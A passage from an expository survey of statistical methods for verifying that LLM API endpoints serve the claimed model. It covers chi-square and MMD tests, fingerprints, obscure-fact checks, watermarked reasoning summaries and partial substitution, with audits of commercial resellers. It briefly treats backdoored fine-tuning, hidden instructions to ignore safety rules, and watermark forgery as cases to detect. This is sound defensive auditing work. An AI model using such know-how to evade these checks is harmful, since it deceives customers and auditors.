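where β is the recorded temperature divided by the endpoint's. From the 30th answer on, the verifier finds the β that best fits the counts so far, calculates the counts $e_i$ that this β predicts, and compares them with the observed counts $n_i$ using the chi-square statistic

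$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(n_i - e_i)^2}{e_i}.$$

Suppose the owner recorded probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% for "sunny", "cold" and "purple". The table shows two possible sets of 100 answers.

| Answers: sunny, cold, purple | Best β | Predicted counts | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87, 12, 1 | 2.06 | 87.4, 11.2, 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 87, 1, 12 | 1.51 | 78.8, 17.4, 3.8 | 34 |

The first set is what an unaltered model would typically produce at half the recorded temperature, so β is close to 2 and the fit is good. In the second set, "purple" now ranks above "cold". Changing the temperature cannot reverse the order of two tokens, so even the best β fits badly.

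The verifier checks the statistic after every answer from the 30th to the 100th, which gives an unaltered model 71 chances to be flagged by mistake. To compensate, RESF divides the permitted false-alarm rate by 71. With a permitted rate of 5% and three recorded tokens, the threshold is about 14.5, so the verifier would flag the second set but not the first.

Rule P misses some tampering because it allows for any lower temperature. If a prompt has only two recorded tokens, with probabilities of 73% and 27%, and tampering changes these to 90% and 10%, Rule P accepts the result because lowering the temperature could have the same effect. A verifier who sets the temperature, and trusts the provider to apply it, could fix β in advance and detect this change.

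Rule P requires β to be at least 1, so it doesn't allow for temperatures above the one used for recording. The owner is therefore meant to record the probabilities at the high end of the normal temperature range. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the false-alarm rate with one prompt rose from 0.03% at a temperature of 0.1 to 1.53% at 0.7, the recording temperature, and 2.12% at 1.0.

A single unlisted token can also trigger Rule P, since the test groups all such tokens into one extra category. If $p_{\text{out}}$ is 0.1% and the first unlisted token appears on the 30th try, the predicted count is 0.03 and the category adds about 31 to the statistic. Rule P would flag a model that Rule E had passed. Chi-square thresholds are unreliable when predicted counts are this small, so the nominal 5% is only a rough guide.

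### What the two methods detected

Both teams tested models of the same five sizes and families. They fine-tuned the models on 5,000 examples from the same public dataset, with and without a backdoor, and compressed them in the same way. The table gives the average detection rate over the five models with one prompt, and the lowest rate for any model with five prompts.

| Tampering | ESF, one prompt | RESF, one prompt | ESF, five prompts | RESF, five prompts |
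|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 93% | 81% | 100% | 99.99% |
| Fine-tuning, last three layers | 70% | 65% | 100% | 99.99% |
| Fine-tuning, LoRA | 67% | 42% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| Backdoor, all weights | 93% | 83% | 100% | 99.99% |
| Backdoor, last three layers | 71% | 68% | 99.6% | 99.99% |
| Backdoor, LoRA | 74% | 42% | 99.8% | 96.4% |
| Weights stored in 8 bits | 55% | 60% | 99.2% | 97.0% |
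| Weights stored in 4 bits | 70% | 76% | 99.6% | 99.99% |

ESF uses one answer per prompt and RESF up to 100, so five prompts can require 500 queries with RESF. But ESF detected LoRA fine-tuning considerably more often with one prompt, while RESF was slightly better at detecting compression. The severity of the fine-tuning may have differed between the two sets of experiments, and Hu and colleagues did not include ESF in their comparison with other methods. It is therefore unclear whether the extra queries improve detection of the kinds of tampering tested. They should help most in detecting a change that leaves the same tokens likely but alters their frequencies.

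RESF can detect very light fine-tuning. After ten training steps on data containing a backdoor, it detected the change in Qwen2.5-0.5B 37.65% of the time with one prompt and 98.8% of the time with five. Different top-k and top-p settings changed the results by only a few percentage points. Lowering the temperature had a larger effect, as expected from the two-answer example. At a temperature of 0.1, the detection rate with five prompts could be as low as about 85%.

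The team also tested the two parts of the objective separately, using one prompt per check on versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B with a backdoor.

| What the search optimised | All weights | Last three layers | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low entropy only | 42.9% | 35.2% | 16.1% |
| Entropy gradient only | 64.3% | 50.1% | 28.6% |
| Both | 89.4% | 62.1% | 42.3% |

Predictable answers evidently make tampering easier to detect and false alarms less likely. When the original model almost always gives the same token, a few different tokens stand out. The experiment doesn't show how much the entropy term reduces false alarms, because the team reports only detection rates for the three versions.

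Neither team reports false-alarm rates for an unaltered model on different chips or serving software. Rounding differences between these setups shift a model's scores slightly, as a small change in the weights does, so prompts chosen to detect weight changes may also detect rounding differences.

### Two guarantees that do not hold

Hu and colleagues support the objective with two propositions, one about false alarms and one about detection. Proposition 5.1 states that the chance of an unaltered model giving anything other than its likeliest token is at most

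$$\frac{H}{\log |V|}.$$

The formula fails when two tokens are equally likely. Their entropy is log 2, or 0.693. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the logarithm of the vocabulary size is 11.5, so the formula gives an upper limit of 0.693/11.5, or 6%, but the model outputs the other token half the time.

For a given entropy, the most likely token has its highest probability when all the other tokens share the rest equally, but the proof assumes that this is when its probability is lowest. Spreading the remaining probability over thousands of tokens produces a lot of entropy, so the most likely token can keep most of the probability. It can lose far more if the rest is concentrated on one other token, because that produces much less entropy.

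A correct limit follows directly from the definition of entropy, which is the average of $-\log p(y)$ over the tokens the model produces. No token has a smaller value of $-\log p(y)$ than the likeliest one, whose probability is $p^*$, so the average is at least $-\log p^*$. This gives

$$1 - p^* \le 1 - e^{-H}.$$

For the two equally likely tokens, the correct limit is exactly 50%. For probabilities of 90% and 10%, the true chance of missing the likeliest token is 10%, while the correct limit is 28% and the published formula gives 2.8%. The entropy term in the objective still makes sense, because the model outputs the likeliest token more reliably when entropy is low. But an owner who relied on the published formula would expect far fewer misses than actually occur.

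Proposition 5.2 states that tampering lowers the probability of the likeliest token by a predictable amount. If *G* is the gradient of that probability with respect to the weights and η is the size of the change $\Delta$, the new probability is supposedly at most

$$p^* - \eta \|G\| + \tfrac{1}{2} L \eta^2,$$

where *L* limits how fast the gradient itself can change. For small changes, however, the probability moves by about $G \cdot \Delta$, which depends on direction. It falls by $\eta \|G\|$ only if the change points exactly against the gradient. A change along the gradient raises the probability by the same amount, and one at right angles to it has almost no effect.

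Hu and colleagues justify the formula by assuming that the attacker picks the direction with the largest drop, but an attacker who wants to escape detection would avoid that direction. Even a random change to the weights typically falls far short of the predicted drop. In a model with 7 billion weights, the change's component along *G* is typically about 1/84,000 of its total size, and half of all random changes raise the probability. Fine-tuning doesn't move the weights at random, so only experiments can show how well the prompts detect it.

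The errors don't invalidate the test, because its thresholds don't depend on either proposition. Rule E's threshold comes from $p_{\text{out}}$, and Rule P's comes from the chi-square distribution.

### How five prompts become one verdict

The detection rates above 96% depend on combining five prompts, but RESF's published procedure covers only one. The obvious way to combine them is to declare tampering if any prompt raises an alarm, as ESF does. For the LoRA-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, one prompt detected the change 37.88% of the time. Under that rule, five independent prompts would detect it $1 - 0.6212^5$, or about 91%, of the time, which is lower than the 98.78% Hu and colleagues report.

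The detection rate alone is possible, because prompts that miss different changes could together detect more than independent ones. The false-alarm rate is harder to explain. It was 1.52% with one prompt and should rise to about 7.4% with five independent prompts, but the reported rate fell to 0.54%. It also fell for the four other models. If an alarm on any prompt counts as an alarm for the whole test, the rate for five prompts cannot be lower than the average rate for the same prompts used singly.

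| Way of combining five independent prompts | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any prompt raises an alarm | 91% | 7.4% |
| At least three raise an alarm | 28% | 0.003% |
| Reported by Hu and colleagues | 98.78% | 0.54% |

A majority vote would reduce false alarms, but it would also lower detection well below the reported figure. Pooling the evidence, for example by adding the five chi-square statistics and comparing the total with a single threshold, could improve both rates. Small deviations on several prompts could then raise an alarm together even if none was large enough to do so alone. The published algorithm doesn't include this step. A verifier using RESF would have to choose a way to combine the prompts and measure that method's false-alarm rate on an endpoint known to serve the genuine model.

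## Statistical comparison of an API's answers with a reference

ESF and RESF both depend on prompts that the owner has optimised using the model's weights. A two-sample test checks whether the endpoint's answers and the reference model's could have come from the same distribution, and it works with ordinary prompts. Customers can take these prompts from their own work, so that the test covers the uses they care about.

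Long answers almost never repeat. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which allows about $10^{255}$ different answers of 50 tokens. Two sets of a few hundred answers may have none in common even when they come from the same model, so counting how often each answer appears is of little use. The verifier instead needs to measure how similar two different answers are.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

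*Model Equality Testing* uses a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let *P* be the reference model's distribution of answers to a prompt and *Q* the endpoint's. A function $k(y, y')$, called a kernel, gives a higher number the more alike two answers are. The distance is

$$\text{MMD}(P, Q) = E[k(y_P, y_P')] + E[k(y_Q, y_Q')] - 2\,E[k(y_P, y_Q)].$$

Each of the first two terms is the average similarity between two answers from the same source. The last term is twice the average similarity between an answer from one source and an answer from the other. If *P* and *Q* are identical, the terms cancel and the distance is zero.

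The kernel that worked best simply counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

$$k(y, y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y_i'\}.$$

It is closely related to the Hamming distance, which counts the positions that differ. Suppose a verifier asks for a three-word description of the weather and gets four answers from each source.

| Reference model | Endpoint |
|---|---|
| cold and wet | warm but dry |
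| cold and dry | warm but wet |
| cold and grey | mild but dry |
| mild and wet | warm but grey |

Two reference answers match at 1.67 positions on average, and so do two endpoint answers. A reference answer and an endpoint answer match at 0.375 positions on average. The estimated MMD is therefore 1.67 + 1.67 − 2 × 0.375, or 2.58.

A permutation test shows whether 2.58 is unusually large. If the same model wrote all eight answers, the labels "reference" and "endpoint" are arbitrary. The verifier can therefore split the eight answers into two groups of four in each of the 70 possible ways and calculate the MMD for every split. The values average zero, and only the actual split and its mirror image reach 2.58. The chance of a value this large is therefore 2/70, or 2.9%, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate flags the endpoint. Larger samples have too many splits to list, so the verifier shuffles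 the labels at random, perhaps 1,000 times.

For its main results, the team instead drew many pairs of batches from the reference model and measured how far apart the two batches in each pair were. This needs far more reference answers than shuffling, but the two procedures had similar statistical power.

The Hamming kernel can't detect every difference. If one model answers "hot dry" or "cold wet" with equal probability and another answers "hot wet" or "cold dry", each word appears equally often at each position for both models, so the MMD is zero even though the models never give the same answer. Other kernels, such as one that counts only identical answers, can detect such differences, but they had much lower power in small samples.

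### How much it detects

The team tested the method by asking models to continue 25 short Wikipedia fragments in five languages, at a temperature of 1 and up to 50 tokens per answer. With an average of ten answers per prompt, or 250 from each source, the median power across several kinds of change was 77.4% at a 5% false-alarm rate, though power depended heavily on the model.

| Model | Weights stored in 4 bits | Weights stored in 8 bits | Watermark in the text |
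|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 79% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 72% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 6% | 43% |

For Gemma, the test's detection rate for 8-bit storage was no better than its false-alarm rate. The test was also poor at distinguishing 32-bit weights from 16-bit weights, which is less of a problem because models are normally served at 16 bits. It detected light fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

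These figures assume that the verifier can compare tokens. Most APIs return plain text, and comparing it character by character lowers the detection rate. For Llama 3 8B, the rate fell from 93% to 38% for 4-bit storage and from 79% to 30% for 8-bit storage. With fifty answers per prompt instead of ten, these rates rose to 100% and 96%. When another developer's model was substituted, the detection rate was 100% even in plain text with ten answers per prompt. When one Llama model was substituted for another, it ranged from 53% to 100%.

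### The audit of commercial Llama endpoints

In the summer of 2024, the team tested 31 endpoints where nine companies served four Llama models. Providers may reasonably run these models in 32 or 16 bits, so the team flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both versions. They set the false-alarm rate at 1%. For the two smaller models, they used programming and chat prompts as well as Wikipedia fragments. A set of prompts cost less than a dollar even at the most expensive endpoint.

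Eleven of the 31 endpoints differed from Meta's published weights. These were all four at Amazon Bedrock, all four at Perplexity, two of four at Groq and one of four at Fireworks. All the endpoints at Azure, Deepinfra, Together, Replicate and Anyscale passed.

The test doesn't identify the cause of a difference, which could be compression, watermarking, cached answers or wrongly implemented sampling settings. Perplexity's answers were less varied than the reference model's, possibly because of its sampling settings. Its version of Llama 3.1 8B also solved only 6% of the programming problems, compared with 67% for the 32-bit reference and 39% for the 16-bit one. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The test also flagged Amazon's Llama 3 8B, but that version solved slightly more problems than the reference.

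A pass is weak evidence for the smaller models. Requiring a difference from both versions costs power, and under the audit's rules an 8-bit copy of Llama 3 8B would almost never have been flagged. The rate was 12% for Llama 3.1 8B and above 90% for the two 70B models. Together had disclosed that it compressed models, yet all four of its endpoints passed. (One of the paper's three authors, Percy Liang, co-founded Together, which the paper discloses.)

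### Ranking one answer among many

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the verifier sends each prompt to the endpoint once and to a local reference model 100 times, then finds where the endpoint's answer ranks among the reference answers. The test draws most of its answers from the reference model because they require only computing time, while the provider charges for every answer from the endpoint.

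Ranking requires a score for each answer. For every token in an answer, the verifier looks up the token's position in the reference model's list of possible next tokens, ordered from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of these positions. An answer containing only the most likely tokens scores 0, and a three-token answer with positions 1, 1 and 4 scores (ln 4)/3, or 0.46. Zhu and colleagues chose this score because it separated models better than four alternatives.

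Suppose the reference model gives nine answers to a prompt and the endpoint gives one. If the endpoint serves the same model with the same settings, all ten answers come from the same distribution. When the verifier ranks them by score, breaking ties at random, the endpoint's answer has a 10% chance of taking each rank. This holds for any prompt, however its scores are distributed, so the verifier can pool ranks from very different prompts. The ranks from an unaltered model, rescaled to between 0 and 1, should be spread evenly.

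The Cramér–von Mises test measures how uneven they are. Let $u_1, \ldots, u_n$ be the *n* ranks in ascending order, and let $e_i = (i - \tfrac{1}{2})/n$ be the value that the *i*-th would have if they were perfectly evenly spread. The statistic adds up the squared gaps between the two, plus a small constant:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (u_i - e_i)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}.$$

Four evenly spread ranks would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 are close to these and give a statistic of 0.02. Ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61, well above the 5% threshold of roughly 0.45. High ranks like these mean that the endpoint often returns tokens to which the reference model assigns low probability.

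Pooling ranks across prompts can hide opposite changes, because they cancel out. If an altered model's ranks all fell in the lower half on half the prompts and in the upper half on the rest, the pooled ranks could still be evenly distributed. The comparison can also miss a change when different answers have the same score.

The team compared the rank-based test with MMD, using 100 endpoint answers for each. The rank-based test used 100 real user prompts once each, and MMD used ten prompts ten times each. The table shows power averaged over the share of requests sent to the compressed model, from none to all. A test that flagged endpoints at random 5% of the time would score 0.05.

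| Model | 4 bits, rank test | 4 bits, MMD | 8 bits, rank test | 8 bits, MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Neither test reliably detected 8-bit storage. The rank-based test was better than MMD at detecting 4-bit storage, especially for Gemma. It was also better at detecting hidden instructions to ignore safety rules, scoring 0.86 to 0.90 compared with 0.75 to 0.82 for MMD. The comparison may understate MMD's power, since *Model Equality Testing* found that this power rises with the number of prompts and normally used 25 prompts.

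Zhu and colleagues also tried both tests on four commercial endpoints, repeating each test many times. The two endpoints for Llama 3.2 3B, at Nebius and Novita, failed each test at least 94% of the time. The results differed for Mistral 7B at Hugging Face, which failed the MMD test every time but the rank-based test only 19% of the time. The endpoint left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After the team restored the space, the MMD failure rate dropped to 21%.

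When the team ran the same models on a different graphics chip, the rank-based test flagged them 6% to 9% of the time and MMD flagged them 8% to 14% of the time, above the nominal false-alarm rate of 5% for both tests.

The rank-based test requires the reference model's token probabilities as well as its answers, so in practice it works only for models whose weights the verifier can run.

### Fingerprints from one-word answers

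One-word answers repeat often, so the verifier can go back to counting. In July 2026, Bruckner used this approach to compare 165 models served through OpenRouter. The random-number question was one of ten tasks, each given in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Most models answered each of the 40 questions 30 times. The frequencies of a model's answers form its fingerprint.

Bruckner measures the distance between two sets of frequencies with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

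$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q),$$

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with logarithms in base 2. It is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when the two models have no answers in common. If one model calls a coin flip "heads" 90% of the time and another 60%, the distance is 0.09.

Bruckner split each model's answers into two halves to see how much a fingerprint varies by chance. On a single question, the median distance between two halves from the same model was 0.075, compared with 0.489 between halves from different models. Averaging over all 40 questions gave medians of 0.140 and 0.463.

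To check an endpoint, the verifier collects its fingerprint and accepts the claimed model if the distance from the reference fingerprint is below a threshold. A higher threshold wrongly rejects fewer genuine models but accepts more substitutes. With the threshold set so that the two error rates were equal, each was 7.3% with all 40 questions (about one genuine model in 14 rejected), 9.5% with 16, and 23.3% with one. The 16-question version takes 240 queries and costs from a few hundredths of a cent to a few cents.

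Accuracy is lower when the reference fingerprint comes from a different provider. When both fingerprints in each pair came from the same mix of providers, a random pair from different models was farther apart than a random pair from the same model 97.1% of the time. This fell to 88.0% when the fingerprints came from different providers. These results are for telling different models apart, so they don't show how well the method would detect compression or light fine-tuning of the same model.

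The census contained several anomalies. The company Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own model, but its answers were at a distance of 0.141 from those of an open-weight Qwen model with 235 billion weights, almost exactly the typical distance between two halves of the same model's answers. This is good evidence that the two models are closely related, but it doesn't show how they came to be related. Resemblance can also be misleading. For example, a model that Nvidia openly derived from Llama 3.3 was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model, presumably because later training had replaced its original answer patterns.

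Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of providers serving the same model. Ten pairs were farther apart than the closest 5% of different-model pairs. This is a much weaker result than Bruckner's claim that these ten differ more than two distinct models typically do. For example, GPT-4 at Azure and at OpenAI were 0.392 apart, less than the median of 0.463 for different models. The claim does hold for the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 3B at Cloudflare and Parasail, which were 0.716 apart. Bruckner notes that updated weights, permitted compression or caching could explain such differences.

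The method requires the first word of an answer given without reasoning, so Bruckner left out models that always reason first, including some of the most capable ones.

### Stored answers from closed models

For a closed model, outsiders can use only the official API as a reference. The verifier records the API's answers and later compares them with answers from a reseller or from the official API again. *Model Equality Testing* notes that the same two-sample test works when the reference sample is an earlier batch from the same endpoint.

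A recording of the official API's answers can reveal a later change, but it can't show that the API was serving the right model when the recording was made. If the API was serving a compressed copy at the time, later checks would accept the compressed copy and flag the full model. A mismatch also doesn't show who made the change. A reseller that forwards every request unchanged will fail the check if the developer has updated the model since the recording, so the verifier has to query the official API again before accusing the reseller.

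### Obscure facts

Records of factual answers can stay valid for months. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions at the edge of what a model knows. Most models give the same answers about well-known facts, and a model answers inconsistently when asked about something too obscure. *KBF* uses questions between these extremes, which the model keeps answering the same way while other models answer differently. The answer doesn't have to be correct, because the test only checks whether the endpoint repeats it.

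The verifier prepares the test in three steps:

1. The verifier asks the official API to propose obscure numerical facts, such as the boiling points of uncommon chemicals.
2. The verifier asks about each fact several times with different settings, and keeps the questions that always get the same answer. The verifier can also discard those that a small, cheap model answers in the same way.
3. The verifier puts the remaining questions to the official API once more and counts how often it contradicts its own recorded answers.

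The last step allows for normal variation in the genuine model's answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave inconsistent answers to 1.3% of 224 questions, or about three. The verifier takes the 99% upper confidence limit for this rate, 4.4%, and flags an endpoint if it has significantly more mismatches than this limit predicts. With 224 questions and a 5% significance level, the threshold is 16 mismatches.

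Fang and colleagues tested 16 models from eight families. They detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price range, and raised no false alarms in 16 tests of the genuine model. Another 28 tests in September 2026 produced no false alarms. If the tests are independent, zero in 44 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 6.6%. Substitutions with a more expensive model were harder to detect (72 of 85), because a stronger model can often answer the factual questions that the weaker one answered correctly.

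The method identifies the model but not its exact weights. None of nine endpoints serving compressed versions of GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 failed the test. The method therefore suits customers who only want to know whether a reseller is supplying the advertised model, but it is unsuitable for detecting compression.

Seven of 28 endpoints at six reseller platforms failed, and six of those seven were advertised as Claude models. Two of the seven were close to the threshold, but another, sold as Claude Opus 4.6, disagreed with the recorded answers 48% of the time, compared with 4% for the official model. Seven platforms sold the same Claude models at both a low and a higher price. The cheaper version of Opus failed at five of them and the more expensive version at one. This is consistent with the low-priced services running a cheaper model, but doesn't prove it.

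The team also measured how long models continued to match their recordings. All 16 still matched after seven weeks. By the ninth week, one of the large Qwen models contradicted 7.8% of its recorded answers, up from 1.7%. After 179 days, ten of eleven retested models still matched, but GLM-5 contradicted 16.5% of its recorded answers, up from 4.2%. A check costs at most $0.67, even for GPT-6 Astra, so retesting the official API alongside the reseller is affordable.

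### Choices between equivalent tools

Some services for AI agents return only the action the model has chosen, such as a call to a calendar program, and no text to compare. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) compares these choices instead. Each test prompt makes a neutral request, such as scheduling a meeting, and offers several tools that could do the job equally well. Models have stable preferences among such tools, which the researchers attribute to training. The verifier shuffles the tools and keeps their descriptions similar in length, so that neither order nor length affects the result.

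The test also uses MMD, with a kernel equal to 1 when two answers to the same prompt choose the same tool and 0 otherwise. The distance is then the sum of the squared differences between how often the reference model and the endpoint choose each tool. If the reference model chooses Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and the endpoint chooses them 20%, 70% and 10% of the time, that prompt contributes $0.4^2 + 0.4^2 + 0^2$, or 0.32, before scaling. Unlike the Hamming kernel, this kernel can detect any difference in these frequencies, given enough answers.

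With 20 prompts and 50 answers to each, the test distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open-weight models, some of which were fine-tuned versions of others. It raised no false alarms when it compared each model with itself. With 10 answers per prompt, or 200 queries in all, it distinguished 94% of the pairs, and with five it distinguished 66%.

For closed models, Wang, Zhao and colleagues used OpenAI's official API as the reference. The test distinguished all 36 pairs of nine OpenAI models, and all nine matched their references when accessed through OpenRouter. A match shows that the endpoint chooses tools as the official model does. The researchers expect a provider's hidden instructions to affect tool choice less than wording, since they can change how an answer is phrased without changing which tool is chosen.

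### Watermarked reasoning summaries

Many closed models reason at length before answering but show the user only a short summary of the reasoning. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents SumMark, a scheme that watermarks this summary so that it can serve as evidence of which model is being served. SumMark needs the provider's cooperation, because an auditor must have access to each model before it goes online.

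The auditor gives each model a secret list containing about 30% of the vocabulary, and limits the overlap between lists. The auditor then trains a small add-on, called an adapter, that makes the model favour the words on its list. The provider switches the adapter on only for the summary, so the answer carries no watermark. To check a response, the auditor counts the listed words in the summary and compares the total with the number in genuine summaries from that model. The separate lists address a weakness of ordinary text watermarks, which is that a provider can put the same one on the output of several models. Each adapter also fits only models of the family and size it was trained for.

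The researchers tested seven substitutions among four models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the test detected the substitution from one summary 97.5% to 100% of the time on average, depending on the subject, and 87.4% in the worst case. Shuffling sentences or deleting words barely changed the detection rate. A bilingual rewriting of the summaries replaced many of the listed words and reduced the average detection rate on mathematics problems to 79%.

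A forger can also imitate the watermark. When the team trained a substitute model on watermarked summaries, the auditor's test accepted up to 63% of its forgeries. Even a genuine watermark shows only which model wrote the summary. A provider could have the promised model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer, and the summary would still pass the test.

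## Telling a substituted model from an honest change of settings

Two honest providers can serve the same weights and still give customers different distributions of answers. Each provider chooses a default temperature, cutoffs such as top-k and top-p, and the precision at which it stores the weights. Some also add penalties that make the model less likely to repeat tokens, or a system prompt, which is an instruction placed before the customer's text. Providers often don't document these choices, and a test against a single reference setting can flag any of them.

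Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, measured how often this happens. Their test has an endpoint pick from short lists of options, such as letters or numbers, 50 times for each of five prompts, and compares the frequencies with those in 1,000 stored answers per prompt from the official model. For the four promised models they studied most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time, averaged over 15 substitutes and the genuine model.

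The team then kept the genuine model and changed its settings in 26 ways. Minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a lower limit on answer length, made the test flag Claude Sonnet 5.5 in up to 31% of audits. Instructions such as "answer in lower case" or "reply in JSON" made it flag DeepSeek Flash at least 99% of the time. An honest provider could plausibly add a neutral system prompt, but some of the larger changes, such as telling the model to prefer the last option, would be odd choices.

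### A null hypothesis that covers many settings

A verifier can avoid these false alarms by widening the null hypothesis. A composite null covers every legitimate way of serving the model. If *C* is the set of legitimate settings and $P_c$ is the promised model's distribution of answers under setting *c*, the null hypothesis is that some *c* in *C* satisfies

$$P_{\text{served}}(y \mid x) = P_c(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } y.$$

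The verifier flags the endpoint only if its answers would be unlikely under every setting in *C*. To do this, it finds the threshold that gives a 5% false-alarm rate under each setting and uses the highest of these thresholds. The audit of Llama endpoints with Model Equality Testing used a composite null of two precisions, and RESF's temperature correction allows for a range of temperatures.

Widening the null hypothesis to include honest changes of settings reduces the test's power. In an earlier example, the promised model answered "yes" half the time and a substitute did so 60% of the time. With 100 answers, a verifier who flags the endpoint at 59 yeses has about 62% power. Suppose an honest provider's system prompt raises the promised model's rate to 58%. The same threshold flags this provider 46% of the time. To bring that below 5%, the verifier has to raise the threshold to 67, which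 reduces power against the substitute to about 9%. Regaining the lost power would take roughly 25 times as many queries, because the gap has shrunk from ten percentage points to two. If a legitimate setting could raise the rate to 60%, the verifier could not detect the substitute with this question, however many times it was asked.

### References recorded at several settings

In the DistDNA experiments, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 changed a model's answers slightly more than the average difference between models of the same family. Lowering it to 0.7 changed them by 0.992 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly more than the 0.988 difference between models of different families.

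Distances this close to the top of the scale make it hard to tell a large difference from a very large one. Hu, Yu and colleagues also used a distance with no upper limit. By that measure, the change to 0.8 produced a distance of 3.05, still above the average of 2.73 within a family, but the change to 0.7 produced a distance of 3.72, below the 4.00 between families.

DistDNA deals with this by recording each known model at several settings. A fingerprint consists of four answers to each of 20 ordinary instructions, all generated at the same temperature and top-p. A text encoder turns each answer into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists, and the method compares two fingerprints prompt by prompt using MMD. Each known model has eight reference fingerprints, with temperatures and top-p values drawn at random between 0.7 and 1.0. To identify an endpoint, the verifier finds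 the nearest reference fingerprint and names the model it came from. Because only one reference has to match well, the verifier doesn't need to know the endpoint's settings.

The team tested the method on 115 checkpoints (saved sets of weights), at 36 combinations of temperature and top-p ranging from 0.1 to 1.0. The checkpoints included versions of one model trained from different random seeds, which made the task harder. The method identified the right checkpoint 81.3% of the time, compared with 73.7% for the strongest earlier method and 0.9% for guessing. A classifier trained on the same references raised accuracy to 89.9%. In a smaller trial with 30 checkpoints and the trained classifier, using eight reference fingerprints instead of one raised accuracy from 82.2% to 99.0%.

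These figures assume that the endpoint's model is in the collection. In a separate trial, the team set a distance threshold meant to accept 95% of fingerprints from known models. The threshold also accepted 83.5% of fingerprints from models outside the collection, and a trained filter reduced this only to 52%. The nearest match is therefore weak evidence that an endpoint runs the named model. Hu, Yu and colleagues warn that a false attribution can do reputational and legal harm, especially when the true model is missing from the collection.

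### When only some requests go to another model

A provider can also substitute another model for only a share *r* of requests. If *P* is the promised model's distribution and *R* is the substitute's, customers receive the mixture

$$Q = (1-r)P + rR, \quad \text{so} \quad Q - P = r(R - P).$$

If a provider sends a fraction *r* of requests to the substitute, every difference in frequencies or averages shrinks in proportion to *r*, and the number of queries needed to detect it grows roughly as $1/r^2$. If *r* is a tenth, detection takes about a hundred times as many queries as when every request goes to the substitute.

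Partial substitution is even harder to detect under a composite null. In the yes-or-no example, sending a tenth of requests to the substitute raises the rate of yes answers by one point, from 50% to 51%, while the honest provider's system prompt raised it by eight points.

The cost is lower when single answers give the substitute away. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, call an answer a "tell" if the promised model would rarely produce it. If the substitute produces tells with probability *q*, the chance of seeing at least one in *m* queries is at least

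$$1 - (1 - rq)^m.$$

With *q* at 50% and a tenth of requests substituted, 59 queries have a 95% chance of producing a tell. Halving the share to a twentieth roughly doubles the number of queries needed to 119, whereas under the $1/r^2$ rule it would quadruple. But the promised model must almost never produce a tell itself, at most about once in 1,150 answers for a 5% false-alarm rate over 59 queries.

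Zhang, Zhang and Qin asked 17 commercial and open-weight models for short random strings, then mixed some of one model's answers into another's. To rank a mixed batch as more suspicious than an honest one 95% of the time, the typical pair of models needed about 64 queries when the substitute gave 5% of the answers, 32 at 10% and 16 at 20%. These figures fit the $1/r$ rule. The team's full test estimates the honest rate of tells more cautiously, and the number of queries it needs again grows as $1/r^2$. With 80 queries, it detected a 30% share 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. That average leaves out 54 of the 272 pairs, which the team considered too hard to separate, mostly because the models were closely related.

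A verifier who has fingerprints of the likely substitutes can also estimate *r*, the share of requests sent to a substitute. Miao and colleagues choose the combination of substitute and share that makes the observed answers most probable. In simulations where half the requests went to a substitute, the typical error in the estimated share was about six percentage points with 250 queries and three with 1,000. The method assumes that the share is the same for every prompt and that the genuine model runs at the recorded settings, so an honest change of settings could look like a mixture of models.

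### Scoring each answer under the promised model

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) combines a composite null hypothesis with a search for individual unusual answers. A new temperature or system prompt tends to shift all the answers, while partial substitution adds a few that remain unusual at any temperature, and the method relies on this difference. The team works at TokenRhythm Technologies, which publishes its own language models.

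The verifier needs the promised model's weights but only text from the endpoint. For each returned answer, the verifier runs a local copy of the model over the text and looks up the probability of each token given the text before it. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability. If $s_t$ is the surprisal of token *t*, $H_t$ its expected value and $\sigma_t^2$ its variance, all at temperature *T*, the answer's score is

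$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

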